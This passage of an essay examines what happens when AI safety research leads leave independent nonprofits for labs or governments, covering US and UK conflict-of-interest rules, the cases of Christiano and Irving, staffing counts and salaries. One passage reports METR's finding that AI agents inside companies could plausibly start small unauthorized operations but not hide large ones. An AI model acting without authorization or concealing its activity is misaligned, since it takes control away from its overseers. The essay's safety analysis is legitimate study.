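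GovAI also kept working in public on questions close to Dafoe's new job. Its 2023 output list includes *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, whose first author, Toby Shevlane, had written papers with Dafoe in Oxford. In 2025, GovAI advised frontier companies on their safety frameworks, the policies that commit them to keep certain risks below a limit (GovAI, 2026). People were therefore working on similar problems inside and outside the labs, and outsiders did not have to rely on DeepMind to publish everything it learned.

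Research that moves into a lab today may be less likely to stay public. Laura Bratton reported in The Information in June 2026 that frontier companies were cutting back on the AI research they publish. In *Career Update* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini recalled Google Brain in 2018 as by far the best place to do research in an open environment. He wrote that a lot had changed in the seven years since, above all Brain's merger into DeepMind, and that he was leaving for Anthropic. His choice of another frontier lab suggests that the differences between labs matter too.

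A board whose lead is about to join a lab could ask which parts of the agenda the lab has agreed to let the lead publish. A general promise of academic freedom is worth less than agreement on a few named projects. Even with such an agreement, the lab could later give the lead more urgent work.

### How a lab move differs from a government move

For the group left behind, the obvious difference is that labs usually pay much more than governments do, often partly in shares. Shares tie the lead's wealth to the company's success and may give the lead a reason to stay until the shares vest. A commenter on GovAI's announcement quoted guidelines from Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, that required its senior vice presidents to own at least $6 million of its stock. Dafoe may well have been too junior for that rule, but its stated purpose, to bring managers' interests closer to those of shareholders,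 applies to smaller holdings too.

This could make a lead less likely to return. Christiano and Irving each went back to nonprofit research after about two years in government, while Dafoe has been at DeepMind for about five. Three careers are too few to establish a pattern, and Dafoe may have stayed because he likes his job. Some lab appointments are also meant to be short. Carlini, for example, said he was joining Anthropic for a year.

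A lower chance that the lead will return has some benefits for the group. Staff have less reason to put off hard decisions, and the board has a stronger reason to give the successor full authority immediately.

Confidentiality affects leads who join governments and leads who join labs differently. A government tester may learn secrets from several labs and be unable to share any of them. A lead at a lab learns much more about one company, including which research methods work on its unreleased models, and that is what the old group would most like to know. The lead may also have to be careful in public. When Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had shown the post to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it. He stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

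The old group's relations with other labs could also suffer. Apollo and METR need several competing companies to trust them with sensitive information. If the founder of such a group joined one of those companies, the others might worry about what former colleagues would tell each other informally. A move to government would cause less worry, because a government institute doesn't sell a rival model.

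The biggest practical danger may be that the lead hires away former colleagues. The lead knows who is good and how well they work together, and a lab can offer higher salaries and better access to models. When Christiano joined the US institute, which was then very small, his colleagues at first stayed at ARC. A lab that wanted the whole team could probably have made most of them an offer.

A manageable loss can become a severe one if the departed lead hires former colleagues. If the lead of a group of three equal researchers leaves and then hires one of the other two, the group keeps only a third of its labor. Its useful output falls by 67% even if its choices are as good as before, and by 83% if they are half as good. These figures don't include the effect of the remaining researcher having nobody to argue with.

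GovAI also lost staff to a lab, though not to the one its founder had joined. It listed three notable departures of core staff between early 2023 and spring 2024. Anne le Roux, who had helped build the new nonprofit after it left Oxford, went to Anthropic as chief of staff to its president. Emma Bluemke, who had turned a loosely organized four-person fellowship into a large program, also went to Anthropic. The third, Lennart Heim, joined the think tank RAND. Anthropic evidently did not need Dafoe's help to recruit from GovAI, so a group can lose staff to the labs even if its lead never leaves.

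## What a departed lead may still do for the group

A lead who changes employers often stays in touch with the old group. They might answer questions by phone, sit on the board, do some research in their spare time, or have a promise that they can return to their old job. Any of these can help the group, but they can also create a conflict of interest with the new job or leave the successor with little authority.

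### Four ties

Informal advice is the least demanding help a departed lead can give. A successor can ask why the lead dropped a line of research three years ago and get an answer in ten minutes. The main conflict is over confidential information. A lead who has seen a lab's unreleased model defeat some method may find it hard to sound neutral when old colleagues propose that method. The effect on the successor depends mostly on who asks for the advice. Questions from the successor do little harm, but calls from staff who disliked the successor's answer do a lot.

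A board seat lets the lead contribute their knowledge to the group's largest decisions and may reassure funders. But a director's legal duties to the group can conflict with duties to a new employer. Directors can also vote to dismiss the lead's successor. To overrule the executive director, a founder needs one ally on a board of three, like ARC's, and three allies on a board of seven.

A departed lead who does part-time research for the group applies their judgment directly to its problems. But the successor then has to manage, and sometimes say no to, the person who designed the agenda. The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest over ideas, because a lead who works on similar problems in both places will struggle to track which employer's information led to which result.

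A right to return makes it easier for a lead to accept a temporary government job, and the group may get its founder back with new experience. But it's probably the worst of the four for a successor, who becomes a caretaker. A board can limit the damage by setting an expiry date on the right, or by promising the lead a research post and letting the successor keep the top job.

### What American law allows

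The main American limit is 18 U.S.C. § 208, which makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a grant or contract, that affects certain financial interests. These include the official's own interests, those of any organization where the official is an officer, director, trustee or employee, and those of anyone with whom the official is negotiating a future job or has arranged one. Giving advice counts as taking part.

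Section 208 covers a former lead who keeps a board seat, even an unpaid one, because the law treats the group's financial interests as the lead's own. It doesn't cover a former lead who only takes phone calls from the group. A promised job probably has the same effect as a board seat for as long as the promise lasts. An unspoken understanding that the group would take the lead back might not be covered, although the lead would be just as tempted to favor the group, and the conflict would be harder to see than if the right to return were in writing.

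An agency can waive the ban in advance, in writing, if it decides the interest is too small to affect the official's work. The agency must release a copy of the waiver on request, though it may withhold some details. Part-time officials on federal advisory committees can also get a waiver if the government's need for them outweighs the conflict.

A broader rule deals with impartiality. Officials have a "covered relationship" with a former employer for one year after leaving it, according to the Office of Government Ethics. The Department of Commerce's *Summary of Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2021) also applies the term to any organization, other than a political party, in which the official is an active participant. The official must stay out of a matter if such an organization is a party to it and a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality, unless the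 department decides that its need for the official outweighs that concern. Unpaid weekend research for an old group would plausibly count as active participation.

Section 209 forbids most officials from accepting outside pay for their government work, so a nonprofit can't top up the salary of a former lead who joins the government full-time. Special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year, can accept such pay, and most can also hold outside jobs.

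Part-time officials face stricter rules if they serve more than 60 days a year. They may not represent anyone before the government in a case pending in their own department, even one they never worked on. Highly paid officials who expect to serve more than 60 days must also file public financial reports, according to the Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006). Christiano works one day a week at CAISI, as the US institute is now called, or about 52 days a year. If he works no more than that, he stays below the threshold, and outsiders probably can't look up his finances.

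Some limits continue after an official leaves. The Justice Department explains that former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific case in which they took a substantial part. The ban lasts two years for cases that were only under their responsibility during their last year. A lead who returns to a nonprofit can start research immediately, but can't argue the nonprofit's side over a grant that they helped to award. The limits can also depend on pay. The Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2024) applies only to civilian staff with base pay below $191,944, so a better-paid lead would need to check the rules for senior staff.

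### Christiano's overlapping roles

Christiano reportedly declined a role at METR because of his post at the US institute, but METR's page about him doesn't confirm this. It lists him as a former technical adviser and board member who is "no longer affiliated", without giving a date or reason. The biography on the same page still describes him as running ARC, so METR may have written it before he entered government and added the note later.

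He would have had good reason to keep his distance from METR. METR's *Updates* shows that in September 2024, five months after his appointment became public, METR sent the US institute comments on its draft guidance about AI misuse. A METR director working at the institute would have had a duty to METR while helping the institute decide whether to take METR's advice. Both organizations also test frontier models, and a company that shares secrets with one may not want the other to learn them.

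The overlap between ARC and CAISI in August 2026 was easier to manage. As ARC's executive director, Christiano has to stay out of CAISI decisions that would affect ARC's finances. There are probably few such decisions, because ARC mostly does theory and doesn't sell anything.

A larger conflict arose a month later, when Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and the committee oversees safety and security throughout the company. The foundation wrote in a footnote to its announcement that, in his role as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

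The law would roughly require him to stay out of OpenAI matters anyway. He goes further by staying out of every model evaluation, which seems wise because a bad result for Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI. OpenAI's committee may well benefit more from his time than CAISI did, but the government loses his help with the model tests that NIST first hired him to run, though CAISI can still ask him about other subjects.

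The foundation did not say when Christiano's recusal began. The Department of Commerce tells employees to withdraw from matters affecting a possible employer as soon as they begin a job search. If a board seat counts as a job, his recusal should have started before the September announcement.

The footnote also covers only his work for the government. If OpenAI offered ARC money or early access to a model, Christiano would be on both sides of the deal, and the natural solution would be for ARC's other two directors, Hoskin and Shlegeris, to decide without him. But Shlegeris is at Redwood Research, and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring with METR in 2026. There's no sign that this caused a problem, but it shows how hard it is in such a small field to find a substitute with no ties of their own.

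### Irving and the British rules

Irving still advises the government institute he left, which could be awkward for his successor as chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he offered to help with recruiting, and few people could describe the job better. But a successor he recommended might hesitate to abandon his priorities.

British limits on former officials depend on grade. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* sets them out as follows.

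| Last grade | How long the rules apply | Which new jobs need approval | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director general and above | Two years | All of them | Usually the prime minister, advised by the Civil Service Commission |
| Director or deputy director | Two years | Those that meet a listed condition | The department |
| Below deputy director | Usually one year | Those that meet a listed condition | The department |

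The listed conditions include official dealings with the new employer in the past two years, work on policy that affects it, and access to its competitors' commercial secrets. Anyone who needs approval must get it before accepting or announcing the job. The government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying for up to two years.

Former officials can need high-level approval even for minor roles. The Civil Service Commission, for example, considered a former government chief digital officer's application for a part-time seat on the advisory board of UKAI, a trade body. Under UK government guidance, applicants can use a shorter form for unpaid work and charity trusteeships, and a return to a former profession counts in their favor. That should help researchers who go back to nonprofits. But the most senior officials normally may not work on bids for government funding, which would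 keep a lead returning from such a post out of some of a nonprofit's most important funding applications.

In practice, the conditions vary a lot. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the UK institute, let a deputy director for international AI policy join Anthropic in March 2025. It barred her from contact with the government for three months and from lobbying for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year. Yet DSIT imposed neither condition on its head of AI engineering, who joined Anthropic's technical staff the day after he left. An official who took an engineering job at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, in April 2026 got a one-year lobbying ban, according to DSIT (2026). Perhaps the department worried more about a think tank that advises governments than about an engineer at a lab.

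That register covers applications from January to March 2026, before Irving left, so it has no entry for him. He may not have needed approval. Resolution was brand new, so he could hardly have had official dealings with it, though any dealings with Timaeus might count because the two merged.

If Irving did receive a lobbying ban, he would need to be careful in his advisory role. The UK government treats answering officials' questions as routine, but it counts asking for a decision or promoting an organization's position as lobbying. When Irving tells the institute that alignment needs more theory, he is giving an honest scientific opinion that also favors a nonprofit specializing in theory.

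### A worked example

Suppose the founder of a five-person alignment group takes a full-time job at an American institute that tests models and makes grants. She keeps an unpaid seat on her old group's board, and the group applies to the institute for $1 million. The table goes somewhat beyond the legal minimum.

| Decision at the institute | Should she recuse herself? | Who decides instead |
|---|---|---|
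| Whether to fund her old group | Yes | A panel with outside reviewers |
| Whether to fund other applicants in the same round | Yes, since rejecting them leaves more money for her group | The same panel |
| Which topics the round covers | Yes, if the list could favor her group | The institute's director |
| Whether the group has met the terms of its grant | Yes | A grants officer who doesn't report to her |
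| Whether to use the group's methods or staff in a test | Yes | The head of testing |
| How to test a model from a lab that funds the group | Yes | The head of testing |
| How to test a model when the group has no stake | No | She does |

When a former lead recuses herself from reviewing her old group's proposal, the other applicants are the easiest to overlook. If the institute can afford one more grant and her old group is close to a rival, a harsh review of the rival helps her old group as much as a kind review of its own proposal. The person who reviews in her place also needs to be independent of her, because a deputy who depends on her for a promotion knows which result she would like. A small institute may have to borrow a reviewer from another agency.

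Giving up the board seat would simplify matters, but even if she cut every tie on her first day, her covered relationship with the group would still rule her out of a grant round six months later. That relationship expires after a year, so at 18 months she could legally judge her old group's proposal. She should probably still stay out of those decisions for as long as she has the job, because a year is short compared with the time it takes to build a research agenda.

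The group's other directors should decide whether to apply for the grant, and the departed lead should have no part in writing the proposal. The group should publish her remaining ties with their start and end dates, any pay or right to return, the size of the grant, and the name of the official who decided on it in her place. It could also report roughly how often it consults her about research, which would show outsiders whether her successor is really in charge.

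The UK institute offers a good model for such disclosures. Ian Hogarth, an investor, held shares in Anthropic and other AI companies when he became its chair in June 2023. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at a price based on the day he took office, so he gained nothing from later events. He agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share inside information with his other businesses. He also withdrew from his investment firm's decisions about companies within the institute's scope. A former lead's conflict is harder to remove, because they would still believe their own research agenda is the right one after selling any shares.

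### Whether overlapping roles are worth it

The best argument for overlapping roles is that very few people understand both the research and the institutions. Within days of arriving at the UK institute, Irving was helping to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, promises that AI companies made at a 2024 summit. He wrote that he has since often seen technical research shape important policy choices. If governments, labs and nonprofits each insisted on people with no other ties, some would have to rely on less capable advisers.

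Overlapping roles can also make a lab's overseers tougher. When Christiano announced his OpenAI seat, he wrote that the AI industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Most new directors would not criticize their own organization so openly. Speaking out will be harder if he disagrees with a decision he has seen the committee make in private.

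The first argument against this concerns trust. In 2024, VentureBeat, citing two anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. Its headline called him an effective altruist, a member of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has many followers in AI safety. If staff objected to that affiliation, recusal could not have resolved the objection, because the rules cover money, jobs and personal relationships but barely address shared beliefs.

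Formal rules can also fail to cover arrangements that look worse than the ones they forbid. Rules about what people do after leaving government, for example, are of little use if those people return at once. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* describes a think tank that hired the official leading the British government's AI program, then lent them back to the government to do the same job.

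The most serious risk for alignment may be that one person's mistakes spread across several organizations. If Christiano is wrong about when current safety methods will fail, then ARC's agenda, his advice to CAISI and his oversight of OpenAI could all be wrong in the same way. If three different people held these roles, they might disagree, and one of them might be right. Recusal doesn't address this risk because it is meant for conflicts of interest, and the problem here is that he brings the same views to every role.

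Working at ARC while advising the government one day a week seems worth continuing, since neither organization has much power over the other. The OpenAI seat is harder to combine with the CAISI role, because CAISI tests models from OpenAI and its competitors. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". CAISI could apply the same standard to his recusal by publishing when it began, what it covers and who now handles those matters.

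## Whether these moves hollow out independent research

ARC and GovAI both kept working after their founders left, but the independent sector could still be getting weaker. Hollowing out means a lasting fall in the sector's capacity to choose and pursue research that labs and governments would not do. A list of people who took jobs at labs can't show whether this is happening, because it leaves out everyone who joined independent groups in the same years and gives the loss of a junior engineer the same weight as the loss of the only person who understood a research plan.

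### A test for hollowing out

A funder who wanted to test for hollowing out would need to count researchers, research leads and distinct agendas separately, because one count can rise while another falls.

| Count each year | Who or what qualifies | Sign of hollowing out |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Anyone doing alignment research full-time at an independent group | The total falls for three years running |
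| Leads | Anyone who has chosen a group's problems for at least a year and still does | The total falls for three years, even if the number of researchers rises |
| Agendas | Any line of research with at least three full-time independent researchers and no close equivalent at a lab or in government | Agendas keep ending because people left |

Growth can hide a loss of variety. Suppose 100 researchers divide evenly among ten agendas. A few years later there are 200 researchers, but 120 of them work on one popular agenda and the other 80 divide evenly among the remaining nine. Ecologists have an index for this kind of change, which here means adding up the square of each agenda's share of researchers and dividing 1 by the total. The effective number of agendas falls from 10 to

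1 / (0.6² + 9 × 0.044²) ≈ 2.6.

That makes the change look worse than it is, since each of the nine smaller agendas has lost only about one person in ten. It also makes sense to check whether each agenda still has enough people to make progress, which is why there is a minimum of three.

The reason an agenda ends also matters. The field would learn something if ARC stopped because it had proved that its approach can't work, but if ARC stopped because its theorists had all joined Anthropic, nobody would know whether the approach could work.

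### A yearly account of leads

Leads are probably the hardest of the three to replace. The number of leads at the end of a year is the number at the start, minus those who left, plus those who were promoted, arrived from elsewhere or came back. The illustrative figures below are for a sector with 50 leads.

| | Balanced year | Labs hire more | Labs hire more, groups promote more | Groups promote fewer |
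|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads at the start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Leave for labs | −4 | −8 | −8 | −4 |
| Leave for governments | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave the field | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Rise from within | +5 | +5 | +8 | +2 |
| Arrive from universities or labs | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Return from government | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Leads at the end** | **50** | **46** | **50** | **47** |

Eleven leads leave in both the second and third columns, but the sector shrinks only in the second. The sector can therefore stay stable or even grow while leads steadily leave.

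A shortage of promotions is easier to overlook than a wave of departures, and may do more harm in the end. If the same percentage of leads leaves every year and the same number of new ones appears, the sector shrinks until arrivals match departures. In the second column, 22% leave and seven arrive each year, so the total settles at 7 / 0.22, or about 32 leads. In the last column, 14% leave and four arrive, so it settles at 4 / 0.14, or about 29. The sector with too few promotions looks healthier for most of the first ten years but is smaller after that.

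Even this is optimistic, because leads train their successors, so a sector with fewer leads will probably produce fewer new ones. Let x be the share of leads who leave each year, s the share of leavers who later return, and g the number of new leads that each existing lead trains per year. Ignoring other arrivals, the sector shrinks over time if

x × (1 − s) > g.

If 10% of leads leave each year, none return, and each lead trains 0.06 new leads a year, the number of leads falls by 4% a year, from 50 to about 33 after ten years. If half of those who leave come back after two years, the number rises by almost 1% a year instead. A sector can absorb many two-year absences like Christiano's and Irving's, but far fewer permanent departures.

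If it takes five years to train a new researcher to be a lead, promotions at groups that stop taking on juniors today will not fall until about 2031.

### Counting the researchers

No public source gives real numbers for this account. The nearest thing is a handful of staff counts, and they disagree.

The best-known count of safety staff at AI labs comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. When the labs declined to say how many people they had working on safety, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate it. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic had 119 of them. Mint published the result in March 2026 in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as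 they claim to?* The three largest labs objected that the estimates were too low but offered no figures of their own.

Glass.ai defined safety broadly, to include alignment, security and the effects of chatbots on users' mental health. It also counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who report bugs for rewards. So its figure of 373 could be too low for safety in general and still too high for alignment.

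An informal count from September 2025, based on web searches and organizations' own sites, covers the whole field of technical AI safety. Its entries, grouped by employer, come to roughly these totals.

| Employer | Full-time technical safety staff |
|---|---|
| Nonprofits and startups | 350 |
| Universities | 130 |
| Frontier labs | 90 |
| Governments | 50 |

The count lists 40 people at Anthropic, a third of what Glass.ai found six months later. Anthropic was hiring, but most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The count also lists 10 people at one Berkeley research center, though a member said the true figure was about 18, and it misses safety researchers at organizations that don't describe themselves as working on safety. On these numbers, independent groups employ either several times as many safety researchers as the labs or slightly fewer.

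The trend is a little clearer. The same compiler estimated about 300 technical safety staff in 2022, half the 2025 figure. The number of independent researchers could have fallen while the field doubled, but nothing in these counts suggests that it did.

About two thirds of the nonprofits and startups on the list had five people or fewer. The sector therefore has many leads for its size, and many groups in which nobody could easily replace the lead.

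A better census of AI safety organizations may be coming. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes a contractor's attempt to find every such organization, along with its headcount and spending, for MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors. The contractor kept finding people who appeared at several organizations. One man held senior positions at four. He had helped fund many such groups and often became an adviser or officer as a result. A careless count would treat him as four leads, though he may not have been choosing research problems at any of them. Headcount and spending also don't show the number of leads or the range of agendas, which matter most for the test.

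### Many applicants, few people to supervise them

Many people want to join the field. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer cohort and about 120 received offers. By one estimate, AI safety research fellowships will together produce at least 2,000 graduates in 2026.

Where those graduates go is harder to establish. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. Of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort, 94% are listed as working at an AI safety organization and 100% at a frontier lab. These categories overlap, so the survey can't show how many people chose a lab over a nonprofit. MATS also warns that the alumni who answered were probably more successful than those who didn't.

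MATS's late-2025 interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders are more informative about leads. Many technical organizations had money but too few senior people to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so the organizations waited for candidates who could set their own direction from the start. That is sensible for each group, but if every group does it, nobody trains the next set of leads and too few people are promoted.

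Automation could make this worse. The interviewees expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over running experiments, and more demand for people who can judge which experiments are worthwhile. Researchers have traditionally learned that judgment by doing the junior work. In a comment under the report, one of its writers added that most organizations start with one person who has a new agenda, and everyone else helps carry it out. Headcounts would barely change if the field lost a few people with new agendas or failed to produce them.

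### METR's hiring shortage

METR is the most widely reported case of an independent group that can't find enough people. Beth Barnes told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR would ideally be many times larger and could already raise the money, but was limited by the supply of talent. On 3 August, 金融界 relayed the interview in Chinese under the headline *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which describes a field that can't hire even at $500,000 a year. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* put METR's staff at about 35.

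The headline is overstated. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR told donors that it had hired excellent researchers, some from top doctoral programs, and an experienced chief operating officer. But it was hiring far fewer people than it wanted. The informal count had put it at 31 people in September 2025, so it may have grown by only a handful in almost a year.

Employers can face a shortage of researchers even as the field grows. If the supply of good researchers grows by 20% and the money to pay them doubles, employers will struggle to hire. METR and Resolution both secured large sums in 2026. Barnes's complaint could equally reflect a sector that is losing people to labs or one whose funding has grown faster than its supply of trained researchers. Knowing how many people turned METR down and where they went instead would help distinguish the two.

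Two researchers are known to have moved the other way, from frontier labs to METR. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety and that the public can't see what is happening inside these companies. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team at about the same time and, according to *'We need more time'* (The Indian Express, 2026), turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He plans to study how misalignment arises in training and whether the field is on track to solve it.

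Evan Hubinger left the independent sector for Anthropic in 2023 and later managed Benton there. Benton then joined the independent sector in 2026, a gain that counting only moves to labs would leave out.

### What the jobs pay

Labs have a reputation for outbidding nonprofits, but the advertised salaries at the richest nonprofits are now about the same.

| Post | Advertised salary | Date |
|---|---|---|
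| METR, research staff | $285,548–503,116 | March 2026 |
| OpenAI, safety researcher on the Preparedness team | $295,000–445,000 | May 2026 |
| UK institute, alignment researcher or engineer | £65,000–145,000 | March 2026 |

The METR figures come from a job board's copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), and the OpenAI figures from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. METR says on its careers page that its base salaries are competitive with those at the top labs, and the comparison supports that claim. The UK institute's maximum is far below METR's minimum.

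Advertised salaries leave out shares, which METR can't offer. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round, so an employee's shares could easily be worth more than the salary. The salaries also come from single advertisements for different jobs, and a five-person nonprofit with one grant may pay much less than METR does. Still, if salary were the main obstacle, METR should have found it easy to grow. It has had trouble growing, which suggests either that shares matter a good deal or that few people can do the work, whatever the pay.

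### When professors leave for industry

Universities went through something similar earlier, when technology companies began hiring their AI professors. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin identified AI professors who left for industry between 2004 and 2018 and compared what students from more and less affected universities did afterward. Students from the more affected universities founded fewer AI startups and raised less money. The effect was significant when the departing professors were tenured, worked at top universities or specialized in deep learning. Gofman and Jin thought the most likely explanation was that the students had learned less about AI.

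If they are right, some of the harm from a departure is to people who have not yet started their careers, and it takes years to appear. That matches the account of leads, in which the number of people each lead trains matters as much as the number of leads who leave. But startups are a poor proxy for alignment research. A university also has a fixed set of students who need teaching, whereas someone who can't find a mentor at ARC can apply to MATS or to a lab.

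In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues used publication records to follow AI researchers over time and model what made them more likely to move from academia to industry. Deep learning researchers and those with more highly cited work were more likely to move.

A count of leads would miss this kind of selection. In the balanced year, seven leads leave and seven replace them, so the total stays at 50. But if each lead who leaves is twice as productive as a replacement, the sector loses half of what those seven contributed. Lab recruiters presumably prefer the best alignment researchers too, though citations are a doubtful guide to quality in a field where some of the most influential work appears on blogs.

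### Where safety research belongs

When a lead joins a lab, how much the sector loses depends on whether the lab would let them do the same research. Irving's main complaint is that labs explore too few strategies. He told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to train models to have good character, use models to help supervise stronger models, and watch closely for bad behavior. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. Resolution's founders believe most safety research at the labs "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental.

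The labs differ in the details. Anthropic mostly explains values to its models and sets a few firm rules, while OpenAI relies on more rules. If only one of these approaches works, the variety will have been useful. But if no form of character training still works once models reach superhuman ability, both labs will fail for the same reason.

Debate is an example of research that labs may neglect. According to Irving, when current models debate, their accuracy decays after a few turns. People can argue for hours, and superintelligent systems presumably could too, so experiments on today's models can't show whether the honest side would win a long debate. Researchers can study the question with mathematics, or with small experiments that imitate the later problem. But a lab has little commercial reason to pay for work on a failure that its products can't yet exhibit, so the field would lose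 this sort of work first if independent research were hollowed out.

Irving also suspects an "evaporative cooling effect" at the labs. People disagree about how far good behavior in training will carry over to new situations, and those who doubt it tend to leave, so the people who remain are more optimistic. He and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already arguing about this at a blackboard in 2018 or 2019. If this sorting is real, it narrows the range of views at the labs but partly protects the independent sector. The researchers most willing to join a lab are those whose ideas are already represented there, and the skeptics who leave labs become potential leads for independent groups. Irving, who once thought most of this work belonged in labs, is one of those skeptics.

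There is also a serious case for researchers joining labs. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that labs are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that releasing models gradually exposes problems early. According to the MATS interviews, a safety measure in a commercial model has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Engineers can learn to make those trade-offs only where such models are in production.

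Resolution's founders concede that no existing alignment theory nonprofit has yet changed how labs train their largest models. A lead who brings an idea to a lab may do more good than one who keeps developing it outside, if nobody at the lab would otherwise use it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made that kind of choice when he joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. He put the chance that technology of the kind Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought that a wiser world would not let private companies take such risks. But he expected Anthropic to build the models with or without him, and shaping how they behave seemed a useful way to help. His argument is strong for work that can only be done at a lab, such as writing Claude's guidelines, but much weaker for theoretical research that can be done elsewhere.

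Outsiders are also getting more access to models. For a risk assessment published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small unauthorized operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission, though the company may ask it to remove a few narrow kinds of information, such as customer data.

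This access weakens the argument that researchers have to join a lab to see its best models, at least for people who test models. It is less useful to a group that wants to train models in its own way, which takes computing power as well as permission. Anthropic has given this level of access to only one organization so far, and a small or unknown group would find it hard to get.

Governments offer a different kind of influence, because officials can act on what researchers find. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the UK institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos model had been widely used in the British government and elsewhere. He also thought some of the institute's work was good because it came from inside government, and some simply because the institute was an independent research organization full of talented people. If he is right, a lead who moves to a government institute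 may continue much the same research there, and the field loses less than the nonprofit does.

But officials can benefit from independent work without hiring a lead. METR publicly released its software for running large numbers of model tests, and at least one government unit now uses it.

### When a large nonprofit does the hiring

Employers other than labs and governments also draw leads away from small groups. Resolution's founders admit that the field lacks experienced researchers who could help found new organizations, and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by trying to recruit the same people.

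Whether that counts as a loss depends on what the recruits do next. Suppose the sector has 50 leads and Resolution hires ten of them from small nonprofits. If all ten become research directors with real control over their areas, the sector still has 50 leads, in fewer organizations. If only six become directors and the other four work on someone else's agenda, the total falls to 46 and up to four agendas may end, although nobody has left independent research. Daniel Murfet and his Timaeus colleagues seem closer to the first case, since learning theory is still one of Resolution's main areas.

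Resolution's hiring policy may matter more in the long run. The organization doesn't currently plan to recruit or develop early-career researchers who need substantial mentoring. Its founders recognize that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and they want suggestions for how the field could create positions like postdocs for people with their own research agendas. Until such positions exist, the field's largest new employer will hire experienced researchers without training many new ones.

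As remedies, the founders propose passing on a small part of their grant. They also promise to speak up for smaller groups with funders, and they would like to share their automation tools. These tools could help a great deal if AI systems take over much of the routine work, because a lead with two colleagues might then test ideas that used to require ten. But the security that labs demand before they share their best models may prevent Resolution from sharing tools that depend on those models.

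### Labs as funders and as a source of recruits

Some of the money for independent research now comes from the labs. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the UK institute's Alignment Project is enough for about 12 of the 60 projects. OpenAI said the grant would not influence which projects were selected, and would let the program fund more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed.

OpenAI's reasons are similar to Irving's. It wrote that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that the field needs outside work that would still matter if today's main methods stop working. A company that believes this has some reason not to hire every promising theorist. But the sum is small, enough to pay about 17 safety researchers for one year at the top of the salary range OpenAI advertised in May.

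The grant seems more likely to increase the range of agendas than the number of independent groups. Many recipients are university researchers who had not worked on alignment before, and they can return to their old subjects when the money runs out. Those who stay could become leads, adding people from outside the existing pool. The best measure of the grant's effect is what recipients are working on two years after their funding ends. The fund got a fifth of its money from one lab, so it also has to consider what happens if that lab loses interest or a grantee's findings embarrass it.

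Labs can supply managers too. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, appointed Devin Kim as president. Kim had been an early employee at xAI, where he led work on research infrastructure and on tools for the later stages of training its Grok models. CAIS (2026) gave him responsibility for its research mission and strategy, while Dan Hendrycks stayed on as executive director.

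The yearly account would list Kim as an arrival from a lab, but it's too early to count him as a lead. His background is in building AI systems, and the announcement mentions no alignment research of his own. He may choose the center's research problems, or he may run the organization while Hendrycks continues to choose them. In the second case, having a capable manager could still give Hendrycks more time to supervise the people who might one day replace him.
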